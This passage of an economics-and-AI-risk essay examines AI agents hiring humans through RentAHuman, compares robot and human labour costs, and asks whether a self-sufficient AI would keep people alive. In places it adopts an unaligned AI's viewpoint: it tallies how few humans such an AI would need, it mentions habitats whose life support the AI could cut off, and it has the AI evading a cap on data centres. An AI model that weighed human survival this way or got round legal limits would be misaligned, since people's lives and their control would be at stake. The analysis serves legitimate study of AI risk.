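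In March 2026, an AI agent hired someone to release a captured lobster into the ocean, according to Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, which draws on the magazine Futurism. The agent's human operators said it had made most of the decisions, including which of dozens of applicants to choose. The worker, a content creator from Mexico, followed the agent's instructions and documented each stage in pictures and videos, from transporting the lobster to letting it go. The agent couldn't perceive these directly, so the operators had to tell it what they showed. The system recorded a payment, but the worker said he had received nothing for two days' work.

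The operators had an interest in making the agent sound capable, and a single trial with one lobster is weak evidence. Even so, the job failed at two steps. Better software would probably have prevented the first failure, since many AI models can already interpret pictures. Other weaknesses in the loop would be harder to remove.

Planning is hardest in the places where the AI most needs a person. It sends someone to the school in Haiti because it doesn't know the school's condition, so it also can't tell the visitor in advance which doors will be locked or whom to ask for the key. It has to plan in short steps and wait for the visitor to report back after each one.

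Instructions can fail when they leave out the reason for a job. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing in Porto that offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. Somebody did it, although the listing never gave the reason for the task. If the police had closed the square that day, the walker could not have judged whether another square would do. An earpiece would let workers ask the AI, but then the AI would have to be available while they work.

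Waiting is one of the dealing costs, t in the inequality. Licklider faced an early form of this problem because the large computers of 1960 were too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. He proposed dividing the machine's time among many users. An AI could likewise direct thousands of workers at once, so each would take up little of its attention. That wouldn't speed up a project that had to wait for one particular worker to return from a mine.

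The pictures from a head camera also leave out what a technician feels, such as a bolt that is about to strip. The AI could ask the technician to describe the feeling, which takes time, or have a sensor added to the wrench, which takes extra equipment.

It is hard for an AI to check the work of people it hires. If it pays someone to hold a sign for two hours, a photograph proves only that they held it for a moment. If it hires someone to look at something it can't see, it can't easily tell whether their report is true. It could send a second observer and compare the answers, but this doubles the price, and the answers would also match if both people stayed at home and guessed that a shop was open. A more intelligent AI would be better at spotting faked evidence, but workers could use AI to produce better fakes.

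Workers risk not being paid. RentAHuman uses escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the employer approves the work. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report a gap in this protection. One of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The employer never accepted the application, and so never paid, although the page had gained a follower. An AI could profit from doing this once or twice, but workers would soon demand money in advance or stop applying.

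### Sign-ups and paid jobs

Workers have so far been easy to find. Shortly after the launch, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported the site's own figures of more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active AI agents, or about a thousand workers per agent. The company claimed 539,000 workers within two weeks. By July the figure was 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and the homepage count has since reached 787,000. Most people who were going to sign up seem to have done so in the first two weeks. The homepage doesn't list the number of completed jobs.

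Mehta and Deshkumar provide the best data on the activity behind the sign-ups. On 20 February they downloaded all 303 listings visible on the site. A listing can ask for many workers, and together these offered 12,049 places. Employers had filled 295 of them, about 2.4%. (The paper once describes the 295 as listings, but its own breakdown makes sense only if they are places.) People had submitted 50,953 applications, or roughly 170 for every place filled.

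Employers had marked 37 of the listings as completed, but 35 of those had no hired worker on record. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many employers took the work and closed the listing without paying, as happened in their own test. Some may instead have closed listings they posted as experiments, or paid workers outside the site. A reporter also earned nothing in that first month, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

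These figures come from the site's opening weeks, and later ones might look better. By October there was clearer evidence of who was doing the hiring. In a study reported by Pérez Colomé, Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, analysed 779 listings. The employer was labelled as human in 676 of them, as an agent in 72 and as something else in 31.

The labels are weak evidence, as YeckehZaare warned, because nobody outside the company can verify them. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including all 99 that had reached the site through software connections meant for agents. Some of those 99 may well have come from AI agents, though a person can use the same connections. Liteplo himself told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents, which settles the main point, since he would have every reason to say otherwise if he could.

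RentAHuman is mostly a place where people hire people. One October job paid $70 for two hours in a Budapest square, holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The employer was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site out. At the launch, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that an AI called "Symbient" was offering $100 for holding a similar sign in a crowded place, and said the whole platform was probably a joke.

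Pérez Colomé reports that only half of the site's jobs require a physical body, and in February more than nine in ten listings allowed the worker to be anywhere. The site therefore gives little evidence of current demand from AI agents for people as senses and hands. It gives better evidence of supply, since hundreds of thousands of people were willing at least to register for work under a software employer. The median listing in February paid $25 per worker. Lee's expectation that people would refuse seems wrong for short jobs, though it may hold for a life spent obeying an earpiece.

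### A human hour and a robot hour

Whether an AI would keep hiring people once robots could do the same work depends on cost. For a robot, the cost of an hour is

purchase price ÷ hours worked over its life + energy + repair + supervision

The cost of a person is the wage plus supervision. Davidson and Hadshar put the pay of American labourers at $13 to $26 an hour. People on RentAHuman asked for more, generally $25 to $70 according to Qazinform, though they were not necessarily hired at those rates. The comparison below uses $20 and slightly favours people by leaving out the cost of supervising them.

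The IDC figures for humanoid robots shipped in 2025 imply an average price of about $24,000. The working life of such a robot is unknown. Assuming that energy, repair and supervision together cost $5 an hour, it would have to last 1,600 hours to match the cost of a worker at $20 an hour, since $15 an hour is left to cover its price. That is 40 weeks of 40 hours, or less than ten weeks of continuous running.

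| Purchase price | Working life | Robot's cost per hour | Cheaper at a wage of $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | 1,000 hours | $29.00 | Person |
| $24,000 | 1,600 hours | $20.00 | Neither |
| $24,000 | 5,000 hours | $9.80 | Robot |
| $100,000 | 5,000 hours | $25.00 | Person |
| $100,000 | 10,000 hours | $15.00 | Robot |
| $1,000,000 | 10,000 hours | $105.00 | Person |

The table assumes that the robot works as fast as the person. At half the speed, it takes two hours to do what a person does in one, so each of its hours must cost no more than $10. Running costs take $5 of that, leaving $5 an hour towards the robot's $24,000 price, so it must last 4,800 hours to match the person's cost. At a quarter of the speed, the running costs alone come to $20 for an hour's worth of human work, so the person is at least as cheap however long the robot lasts. Directed labour changes the comparison in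 the same way. If an AI's advice doubled what people got done in an hour but did nothing for robots, the robot would again need to last 4,800 hours to compete.

Repair costs can also determine whether a robot is cheaper than a worker. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has seized. If it works 40 hours between repairs and each repair costs $800, repairs alone cost $20 an hour, so the worker would be cheaper even if the robot were free.

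Falling robot prices are making human labor less competitive. Davidson and Hadshar cite an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, compared with earlier forecasts of 15 to 20%. A robot that lasts 5,000 hours, with the same running costs, would match a wage of $20 an hour if its price were $75,000. One that costs $100,000 today would fall below that price within a year at the faster rate and within two years at the slower rates. Lee's million-dollar prototype would take about five years if costs fell by 40% a year, and about 16 if they fell by 15%, provided it also came to last 5,000 hours. The uncertainty about when a good robot will exist matters more than the uncertainty about how soon it would become cheap.

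People keep their advantage longest in work that is rare and scattered. A robot that lasts five years and is installed for a task that takes one hour a week works only 260 hours. At $24,000, it costs about $92 for each of those hours before running costs, which is more than the highest rates people usually ask on RentAHuman. An AI could move one robot between sites, but it would have to pay for the travel, whereas people already live near most of the places where something might need doing.

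People can do an hour's errand for $20 only because they earn a living in some other way. If robots had taken the other jobs, the AI would have to pay enough for the hour to support a person for the week, or find that person more work. So the upkeep, k in the inequality, could rise while the replacement cost, a, was falling.

### Recordings of the work

People who do physical work under an AI's direction also help to automate that work. Davidson and Hadshar give lack of data as one reason why physical work will be automated later than office work. Office workers leave documents, meeting notes and screen recordings that an AI can learn from, while recording physical tasks is expensive. A worker with a camera and an earpiece produces such a recording during an ordinary shift. The AI then has the instruction it gave, a video of how the worker carried it out and a note of whether it worked.

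Robotics companies already pay people to do tasks just so the tasks can be recorded. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app, usually known for supplying line cooks to restaurants, that pays people to wear a camera while they do household jobs. The companies buy the footage because robots can't learn hand movements from what is on the internet. RentAHuman also advertises the collection of "human data", and JURIST found that the jobs listed there include filming an ordinary hour. SK hynix is similarly trying to turn its engineers' judgement into data inside a chip plant.

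Individual workers have little reason to refuse to sell footage of their work, even if robots will use it to replace them. Suppose a task costs $20 each time a person does it and is done a million times a year. If footage from 10,000 people would let robots do it for $10, a company would save $10 million a year, so it could pay each person $100 and recover the money in about five weeks. A worker who refused would lose the $100 without saving anyone's job, since the other 9,999 recordings would do nearly as well. Workers as a group might prefer that nobody sold, but they would have to organise to prevent it.

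Film shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses, which is Rodney Brooks's objection to it. Jobs that depend on a delicate touch should therefore last longer than jobs that only involve looking, carrying and placing. Robots can also learn by trial and error instead of copying people, and Cotra thinks it is important that researchers have begun to use both methods on physical tasks. Even if everybody refused to be filmed, that might only delay the change.

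The usual reply is that new tasks keep appearing. New machines break in new ways, and somebody has to fix each fault before there is any footage of how to do it. Davidson and Hadshar expect people to keep operating old equipment for a while as factories build new equipment designed for robots. Starship, a company that makes small delivery robots for pavements, also lends the reply some support. Six years before his debate with Cotra, Lee wrote that its robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects this is partly because maintaining them takes human labour.

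How much work this leaves for people depends on how long robots take to learn each new task. Suppose that 1,000 new kinds of task appear every year. If robots take ten years to learn each one, people will have 10,000 kinds of task to do at any time. If robots take one year, people will have 1,000, and if they take a month, about 83. If the learning time fell from ten years to a month, new tasks would have to appear 120 times as fast to keep people as busy as before. General-purpose robots of the kind Cotra expects might manage many new tasks at the first attempt, in which case more new tasks would add little work for people.

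## Other services: backup, information and variety of thought

If robots can learn a new physical task almost as soon as it appears, people will have to offer AI something other than physical labour. Writers have suggested four services that might stay useful for longer: rebuilding technology after a disaster, providing evidence about history and other intelligent life, thinking in ways that machines don't, and looking after a habitable planet.

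Even if AI valued a service that humans provide, most people might gain little from it. An AI that wanted human advice, for example, could imprison a dozen advisers. Four questions apply to each service. Does it require living people, or would records or simulations be enough? Does it require many people? Do they have to be free and well? And could the AI get more by using the same resources for something else?

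### Letters to a future AI

Some writers address these arguments to AI itself, hoping that future systems will read them online or in their training data. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) offers around 40 reasons to spare humanity. He writes mainly for a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent, because a superintelligence could work out his arguments on its own. He estimates about a 1% chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer.

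Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) drew on Turchin for a shorter letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, posted on LessWrong. Chakrabarti (2025) revised it to also ask AI not to enslave people or wreck the ecosystem they live in.

Many of the reasons in these letters would apply even if people were of no use to the AI. For example, the AI might be in a simulation that tests how it treats people, or other powerful beings might judge it by how it treated people.

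Another argument is that the AI might keep people alive in case it finds a use for them later. Miller and colleagues suggest that killing people and then recreating them could take more resources than keeping them alive, but they give no figures. Suppose the AI sees a 1% chance of ever needing people, and recreating them from stored DNA and records would take 1,000 units of resources. If it kept only the records, it would expect to use 10 units, plus whatever storage required. Keeping people alive would take less only if their upkeep over the whole wait came to less than that total. If recreation were impossible, living people would be worth more as insurance, but a small breeding population would serve that purpose as well as eight billion people.

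One reader of the letter replied in the role of an AI with no interest in people. The AI said it would probably keep people "in some form" while it was unsure whether they could help, but it expected to work out the best strategy eventually and warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long." Another reader worried that arguments like these might persuade an AI to keep people alive without giving it any reason to make their lives worth living.

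In a point-by-point rebuttal, a LessWrong writer accepts some of the letter's reasons but thinks they justify keeping only a few thousand people. He points out that conserving three-toed sloths doesn't require a billion of them. He would put the survivors in a space habitat, where the AI could shut off life support if they caused trouble.

### Rebuilding after a disaster

In 2012, Sotala asked for arguments that AI will need people. One author who replied had interviewed Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. According to this author, Vinge had said that if all the machines disappeared, people would build their way back to a singularity because it was in their nature. Keeping people was therefore "a kind of backup system".

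Vinge also compared life to tangled computer code, from which it is very hard to remove every dependency. This comparison is about whether AI still depends on people, since an AI might wrongly believe it could do without them. That risk would be a good reason to phase people out slowly, one service at a time, and see what broke.

People could serve as a backup for AI because people and machines fail for different reasons. A severe geomagnetic storm or a flaw in software that every machine runs could disable all of an AI's hardware at once, but people could survive because they need food and water, not chips. Spare machines offer little protection against a fault that they share with the originals.

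People are useful to a particular AI as a backup only if they would survive the disaster, rebuild AI, and build one that shares the old one's goals. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance this century of a disaster that destroys every machine the AI has but spares people. If people then have a 50% chance of rebuilding AI, and the new AI has a 10% chance of sharing the old one's goals, the chance that keeping people rescues those goals is 1 in 20,000. If the AI instead used the same resources to build an automated vault on the Moon that would survive nine in ten such disasters, the chance would be 18 in 20,000.

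People do better as a backup if the AI is mainly guarding against a flaw in itself. A vault containing the same flaw might survive only one such disaster in 100, which would make people five times as good a backup as the vault. The AI could also improve people's chances of restoring its goals by leaving them a durable copy of its code, so that they would only have to build a computer to run it.

In *Living with AGI*, the pseudonymous essayist funnyfranco (2025) describes a world in which AI keeps people as caretakers in case its own systems fail. The AI would keep their numbers low, limit their reproduction, and condition them to be content without being free. He doesn't think this is likely and agrees with readers who find the essay weak. He also concedes that an AI could almost certainly build systems to do everything the caretakers did.

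His caretakers would also serve poorly as Vinge's backup. A few thousand people might restart a site that the AI had stocked and prepared, but Lee thought thousands far too few to keep an AI civilisation going, let alone rebuild one. One of the essay's readers pointed out that conditioning people to obey could remove the ability to improvise that made them worth keeping. And people in a habitat that depended on the AI's machines for air and food would die when those machines failed.

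A working backup would have to be a large population, though not necessarily a happy one, that could feed itself, teach its children engineering and live without the AI's help. But people that independent could also build a rival AI while the first one was still running, and the first AI might consider that a greater danger than the disaster the backup was meant for.

### Evidence about the past and about aliens

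Turchin thinks an AI planning to expand into space will want to know what other AIs it might meet there. It could simulate human history many times and record how often AI emerged and what kind it was. The results would help it estimate how common such AIs are and explain why people have seen no sign of them. He argues that killing people early on would make the simulations harder to run. Chakrabarti adds that humanity, as a real example of an advanced species produced by evolution, could help an AI understand other such species.

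Records could provide much of this evidence. Turchin writes that every person carries unique information, and that preserving it might take few resources, whereas reconstructing it later could be almost impossible. He asks an AI that must kill humanity to freeze or scan people's brains first. By his estimates, information about humanity would fit in a few milligrams of advanced computing material, while a small group of people would need a space base of up to several thousand tons. A station for everyone would weigh about 100 billion tons, and the Earth weighs 60 billion times as much. He argues that even this station would take few resources for an AI that could use the whole inner solar system. But an AI that wanted only the information would need just the few milligrams of material.

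Living people could still answer questions whose answers nobody had thought to record, but an AI wouldn't need many people for this. If it tested 10,000 people chosen at random, it could estimate what share of humanity would behave in a certain way to within about one percentage point. Testing the other eight billion would add almost nothing. A larger population wouldn't tell the AI much more about alien civilisations either, because all people share one history of inventing AI. The AI would learn more about how civilisations develop by watching several separate societies.

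The AI would have to avoid interfering with those societies, or it would mostly be observing the effects of its own actions. This gives it a reason to leave people alone, but not to look after them, since it could also learn from a famine or a war. Good enough simulations would remove that reason, although the AI might want one real society to check them against.

### Looking after the planet

An AI might want to keep the Earth habitable, either because a stable climate suited its equipment or because it valued living things as a source of information. Turchin calls the Earth possibly one of the most unusual planets in the universe and recommends preserving it for what an AI might learn from it. He also admits that this would require an AI in its early stages to give up more resources than any other form of preservation. The Earth weighs about as much as all the other rocky planets combined,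 so an AI that wanted to quickly surround the Sun with solar collectors would want it as raw material. The Earth's strong gravity makes it less attractive for this purpose, because lifting material off an asteroid takes much less energy.

None of this requires people. Plants and microbes keep oxygen in the air, as they did long before humans existed. An AI that wanted a cool planet might even see people as a problem, because they have warmed the climate. People could help tend and protect ecosystems, but that is physical work, so they would again be competing with robots. Chakrabarti asks AI to protect people and the ecosystem together, but an AI could keep the forests and remove the people.

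### Variety of thought

Chakrabarti also suggests that people might process information in a way that complements AI. Among billions of people, he writes, a few may produce ideas very different from any that came before, while the rest sustain the civilisation those few depend on. This is one of the few arguments in the letters that require a large population. It also requires a fairly free one, because people who had learned to think what the AI wanted would add little variety.

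Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to such proposals in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that people are useful for many things but argue that people are rarely the best solution to any of them, and that "happy, healthy, free people" almost never are. If a superintelligence did benefit from diverse advice, they say, it could design a wide range of AI minds, which could differ from each other far more than people do and use much less energy.

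A standard result in statistics helps test this. Suppose an AI and a person estimate the same quantity, and neither is consistently too high or too low. Giving some weight to the person's estimate helps only if the correlation between their errors is lower than the AI's typical error divided by the person's. If the person's errors are typically ten times as large, the correlation must be below 0.1. Even with no correlation, the best combination would reduce the AI's typical error by only about 0.5%. A second AI as accurate as the first would reduce it by about 2.5%, even if the two AIs' errors had a correlation of 0.9.

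So Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right wherever AI is much more accurate than people. But this conclusion rests on a weak assumption, that neither estimate leans consistently one way. If every mind an AI designs inherits the same mistaken belief from it, averaging their answers won't remove the mistake. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, warn that AI systems overseeing other AI systems may share their blind spots. People acquired their beliefs differently, so they might notice the mistake. An AI that suspected a blind spot could also train new minds from scratch on different data, but it would have to know what to vary.

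The table applies the four questions to each service.

| Service | Living people? | Many? | Free and well? | Worth more than the alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Yes | Yes, to rebuild industry | Independent, but not necessarily happy | Only if the AI fears a fault that all its machines share |
| Evidence about the past | No, once the AI has good records | No | No | Records probably; living people probably not |
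| Evidence about how societies develop | Yes, unless simulations are good enough | A few separate societies | Left alone, but not necessarily well | Doubtful |
| Variety of thought | Yes, or simulated people | Only if rare talent matters | Fairly free | Doubtful, unless AI minds share a blind spot |
| Looking after the planet | No | No | No | No |

### How mixed teams perform now

Yudkowsky and Soares support their argument with evidence from existing AI. They say that a person and a chess program together play better than a person alone but worse than the program alone, and that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone.

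The best-known evidence on teams of people and AI is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Teams did better than people alone but worse than the stronger partner alone, whether that was the person or the AI. The shortfall was g = −0.23, where g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams in the meta-analysis gained 0.46 when the person was better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. In one example that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) takes from the meta-analysis, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

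Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, teams fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever partner did better alone, or 3.5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves and results varied widely between experiments. But the two meta-analyses found the same pattern despite sharing almost no studies.

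A team does better than its AI only if it corrects more of the AI's mistakes than it introduces. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. If a doctor corrects 40 of its mistakes but wrongly overrules it in 50 other cases, the team gets 890 right. If the AI gets 990 right, a doctor who corrects all ten mistakes but wrongly overrules it 11 times brings the team down to 989. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out formal conditions of this kind in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and applied them to seven sets of clinical data. They describe a "dominance trap", in which an AI that is much better than its users can make them less likely to step in when it is wrong.

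Some teams do beat both of their members. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an algorithm recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, one without the person and one without the language model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzes the studies behind the 2024 paper and links better teamwork to telling people how their decisions turned out. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the average, but their claim has exceptions, and better-designed teams might produce more.

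However, most of these experiments test whether people make good use of AI, rather than whether AI could make good use of people, which is what would matter once AI is self-sufficient. When a person has the final say and overrules a correct AI, the team's score falls. An AI with the final say could ignore bad advice, so if it judged the advice well, it would lose only the time and money spent asking.

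Xu and colleagues came closer to testing this. They gave nearly 1,600 questions to a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, and to people recruited online, then used a rule to choose between the two answers based on each side's confidence. On the questions they held back for testing, the model alone got 68.9% right and a majority vote of the people got 49.9%. The combination got 69.3%, only 0.4 points more than the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule could have reached about 78%. The rule missed most of those questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

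People therefore correctly answered more than a quarter of the questions that the model got wrong. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, since many of the questions were multiple choice. People came closest to the model at spotting deception, and on one set of conversations they scored slightly higher, with 83.3% against 81.7%. The model scored 98.3% on a set of short factual questions, which Xu and colleagues excluded from the combination because there was so little room for improvement.

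Later systems could move these numbers in either direction. As AI makes fewer mistakes, people have fewer to correct, and an AI that can detect when it is likely to be wrong won't need to ask for help as often. But the remaining human advice would be more valuable, because the AI could ask for it only where it might help. Current models learn largely from human writing, so they may share human mistakes, whereas a system that learned mainly from its own experiments might make different ones. Experiments that produce such numbers need tasks with answers that researchers can check, so they leave out choosing what to investigate and judging whether research is good.

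Studies of humans working with AI don't normally compare adding a person to an AI with adding a second AI that was trained differently. That comparison would test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about diversity more directly than any result from chess or medicine.

If people turned out to catch mistakes that no available AI could, they might be worth consulting even if they caught very few. Suppose a panel of people prevents one bad decision in every 1,000 it reviews. Its advice is worth only 10 cents per decision when a mistake costs $100, which wouldn't cover the time it took to ask, but $1 million per decision when a mistake costs $1 billion. An AI could therefore keep paying for human judgement on its largest decisions long after it had stopped asking about ordinary ones, but it would need only a small panel.

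## Comparative advantage and the cost of keeping people

If AI needs only a small panel of advisers, nearly everyone else has only ordinary work to sell, and an AI with good robots could do that work better itself. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two sides can still trade when one is better at all the work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith applied this argument to machines. He accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task, but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs.

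An article on the economics website Econlib explains comparative advantage with a weaver's workshop in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master weaver does everything faster than the apprentice, including winding yarn onto bobbins, so he has an absolute advantage in both weaving and winding. But when he spends an hour winding, he loses an hour of weaving, and the apprentice weaves too slowly to make up for it. The apprentice therefore does the winding. He has a comparative advantage in it because he gives up less weaving than the master would to wind the same amount of yarn.

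### Panels and repairs

Suppose an AI and a village of ten people both make solar panels and do repairs. The AI has 100 hours of machine time a day, and the villagers have 100 hours of labor, ten each.

| | Panels per hour | Repairs per hour | Panels given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Villagers | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If each side works alone and splits its time evenly, the AI gets 500 panels and 250 repairs, and the villagers get 50 panels and 100 repairs. That makes 550 panels and 350 repairs in all.

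Now the villagers stop making panels and do 200 repairs. The AI needs 30 hours to do the other 150, so it has 70 hours left for panels and makes 700. Together they do as many repairs as before and make 150 more panels, without either side working longer.

They can share the gain by trading. If the AI buys 100 repairs for 100 panels, it ends up with 600 panels and 250 repairs, and the villagers end up with 100 of each. Both sides gain at this price, as they would at any price between half a panel and two panels per repair, though near the bottom of that range nearly all the extra panels would go to the AI.

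The example proves that some exchange benefits both sides as long as the AI's machine time is limited and neither side can coerce the other. It doesn't prove that people earn enough to live on. If each villager needs 12 panels a day to survive, trading at one panel per repair raises their daily panels from five each to ten, and they still starve. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

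Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, built an online tool that demonstrates the same result. However far ahead the AI is, people and AI together produce the most when people do some of the work. Krier acknowledged in a reply under his post that this isn't enough for people to flourish and that they would also have to rely on other mechanisms.

### The most an AI would pay

A villager does two repairs in an hour. The AI could do them in 0.4 hours, or make four panels in that time. If a panel is worth $10, the AI would therefore pay up to $40 for an hour of a villager's work.

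That assumes the AI can't get more machine time. If it can, it doesn't have to give up any panels, because a new machine can do the repairs. An hour of a villager's work is then worth 0.4 times the cost of an hour on the new machine, and that value falls as machines get cheaper.

Say that a villager needs $8 per hour worked to live, and that instructing and checking the villager costs the AI $2.

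| Cost of a machine-hour | Value of a villager's hour to the AI | Highest wage after dealing costs | Wage minus upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $40 | $38 | $30 |
| $50 | $20 | $18 | $10 |
| $25 | $10 | $8 | $0 |
| $10 | $4 | $2 | −$6 |

Once a machine-hour costs less than $25, no wage is both low enough for the AI to pay and high enough for a villager to live on. If the cost starts at $100 and halves every two years, it reaches $25 in four years. The villagers' comparative advantage doesn't change in that time, because they still give up half a panel for each repair while the AI gives up two.

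Cheap machines would also lower the price of some things people need. Suppose $5 of the $8 goes on manufactured goods whose price falls in proportion to the price of machine time, and $3 on land and energy whose price stays the same. The wage then falls below upkeep once a machine-hour costs less than about $14, rather than $25. At the same pace of decline, this gives the villagers less than two extra years.

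Most people in rich countries start further above subsistence than the villagers. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts the average return to labour at about 20 times subsistence, so average pay would have to fall by 95% to reach it. In the paper's simple model of advanced AI, machines substitute perfectly for workers, and wages fall as machines accumulate.

### Why horses lost their jobs

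Something similar happened to British horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that 3.25 million were at work in 1901. By 1924, after the internal combustion engine arrived, there were fewer than two million. Clark observes that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

Smith returned to the horses when he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026 with some clarifications. He thinks feed was less of a problem than the urban land that stables took up and the time that people spent on horses. Both were worth more in other uses once there were motor vehicles, so a horse's upkeep could become unaffordable even though calories were getting cheaper.

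The comparison between horses and people fails in several ways. Unlike horses, whose owners decided whether they lived and bred, people can refuse work, retrain, operate machines, own land and shares, and vote for taxes on the owners of AI. Retraining would stop helping once AI could do every job for less than a person's upkeep. Property and votes would still help, but only if the AI respected them. The comparison is still fair for somebody who owns nothing and lives on wages.

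### Scarce computing power

Smith makes the best case for continued high wages, and it depends on computing power being scarce. In his example, an AI using one gigaflop of computing power for an hour produces $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it to treat the patient would mean losing $2,000 of engineering work to gain $1,000 of medical care, so the human doctor treats the patient.

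One reader objected that AI would become extremely cheap, as microchips and solar panels had. Smith answered that comparative advantage would still matter however abundant AI became. More AI would make society richer and increase its demand for AI, so the cost of diverting AI from its best use would keep rising.

This is right at any given moment, when the amount of computing power is fixed, but over time the AI's owner can buy more. If another gigaflop-hour costs $100, the owner can leave the first AI at its engineering and put a second to work as a doctor for a net gain of $900. The human doctor couldn't compete even if she worked for nothing. On Smith's numbers, she gets the work only if the extra computing power costs more than $800. Rising demand would keep the price that high only if supply were hard to expand.

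Noah Smith thinks something other than energy might limit the supply of computing power, because under a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. Steve Newman, another blogger, questioned this in an email exchange he later published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. He suggested that the world could keep building the previous kind of plant if the newest kind became too expensive, and Smith agreed.

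Newman also asked why a planetary overlord who cared only about material wealth would feed human workers instead of putting everything into chip plants, solar panels and mining robots. Smith compared this to a textbook case in which one person owns all the world's resources and everyone else starves. They agreed that people would have plenty of work if the growth of AI were limited by nature or by law, such as a cap on the energy data centres could use. Without either limit or some way of sharing the wealth, a potentially large part of the population would become very poor. Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board.

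Their agreement is a sensible answer about jobs in a society that people govern. But a cap on data centres works only while somebody can enforce it. A self-sufficient AI with its own goals would have a reason to get round the cap, which would leave only the natural limits.

An Econlib article describes one physical limit on cheap computing. The transistor gates on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart, centre to centre, while the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres across, the width of a carbon atom. The article concludes that chips can get only about 140 times denser. That is a ratio of lengths, so the number of transistors in a given area could in principle rise by much more. In the village, wages fell below upkeep once a machine-hour became just four times cheaper. The article also reports that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the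 first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. These figures give no reason to think that the limits to cheap computing would stop prices falling before human wages reached upkeep.

### How close a substitute AI is

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, is optimistic because he argues that AI and people are different enough to go on specialising, whereas engines could replace horses almost perfectly. He points out that workers still receive 50 to 60% of income, even though machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800. When machines make one thing cheaply, people have more money to spend on things that still need workers. Each worker also has more equipment to use, and new machines create new jobs.

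He also argues that AI's general intelligence doesn't make this time different. Low-skilled workers have grown richer over three centuries, even though population growth, transport and communications have put the average worker in competition with hundreds of millions more people, many of them better at every task.

Competition between people could never push wages permanently below what it costs to stay alive, because nobody could work for less than that for long. Competition from AI could push wages below that level, because running a copy of an AI may cost less than feeding a person.

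Labour's share of income has also been less steady than Tabarrok suggests. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), it fell from 67.8% to 58.4% in the United States between 1987 and 2019. Tabarrok attributes the apparent decline to statistics that miss benefits such as health insurance, but the paper's figures include them. The paper does support him on wages, estimating that more automation would shrink labour's share further but still raise average pay, because total income would grow enough to more than offset the smaller share.

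How long that can last depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers switch between people and AI when their relative costs change. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces labour's share of income if the elasticity is above one, but reduces wages only if it is above a second, higher threshold. Between the two thresholds, wages rise while labour's share falls, and Tabarrok could be right for as long as the economy stays in that range. An AI that can do every job moves the economy towards perfect substitution, which is above both thresholds.

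### Land and energy

So far the villagers have paid a fixed price for land and energy. Newman points out in the emails that a farm could become a solar farm, and the electricity lighting people's homes could power construction instead. If the AI could earn $15 from the land and energy needed for each hour of a villager's work, the villager has to pay $15 to rent them instead of $3. Upkeep then rises from $8 to $20 an hour, and the AI stops hiring when a machine-hour falls to $55 instead of $25.

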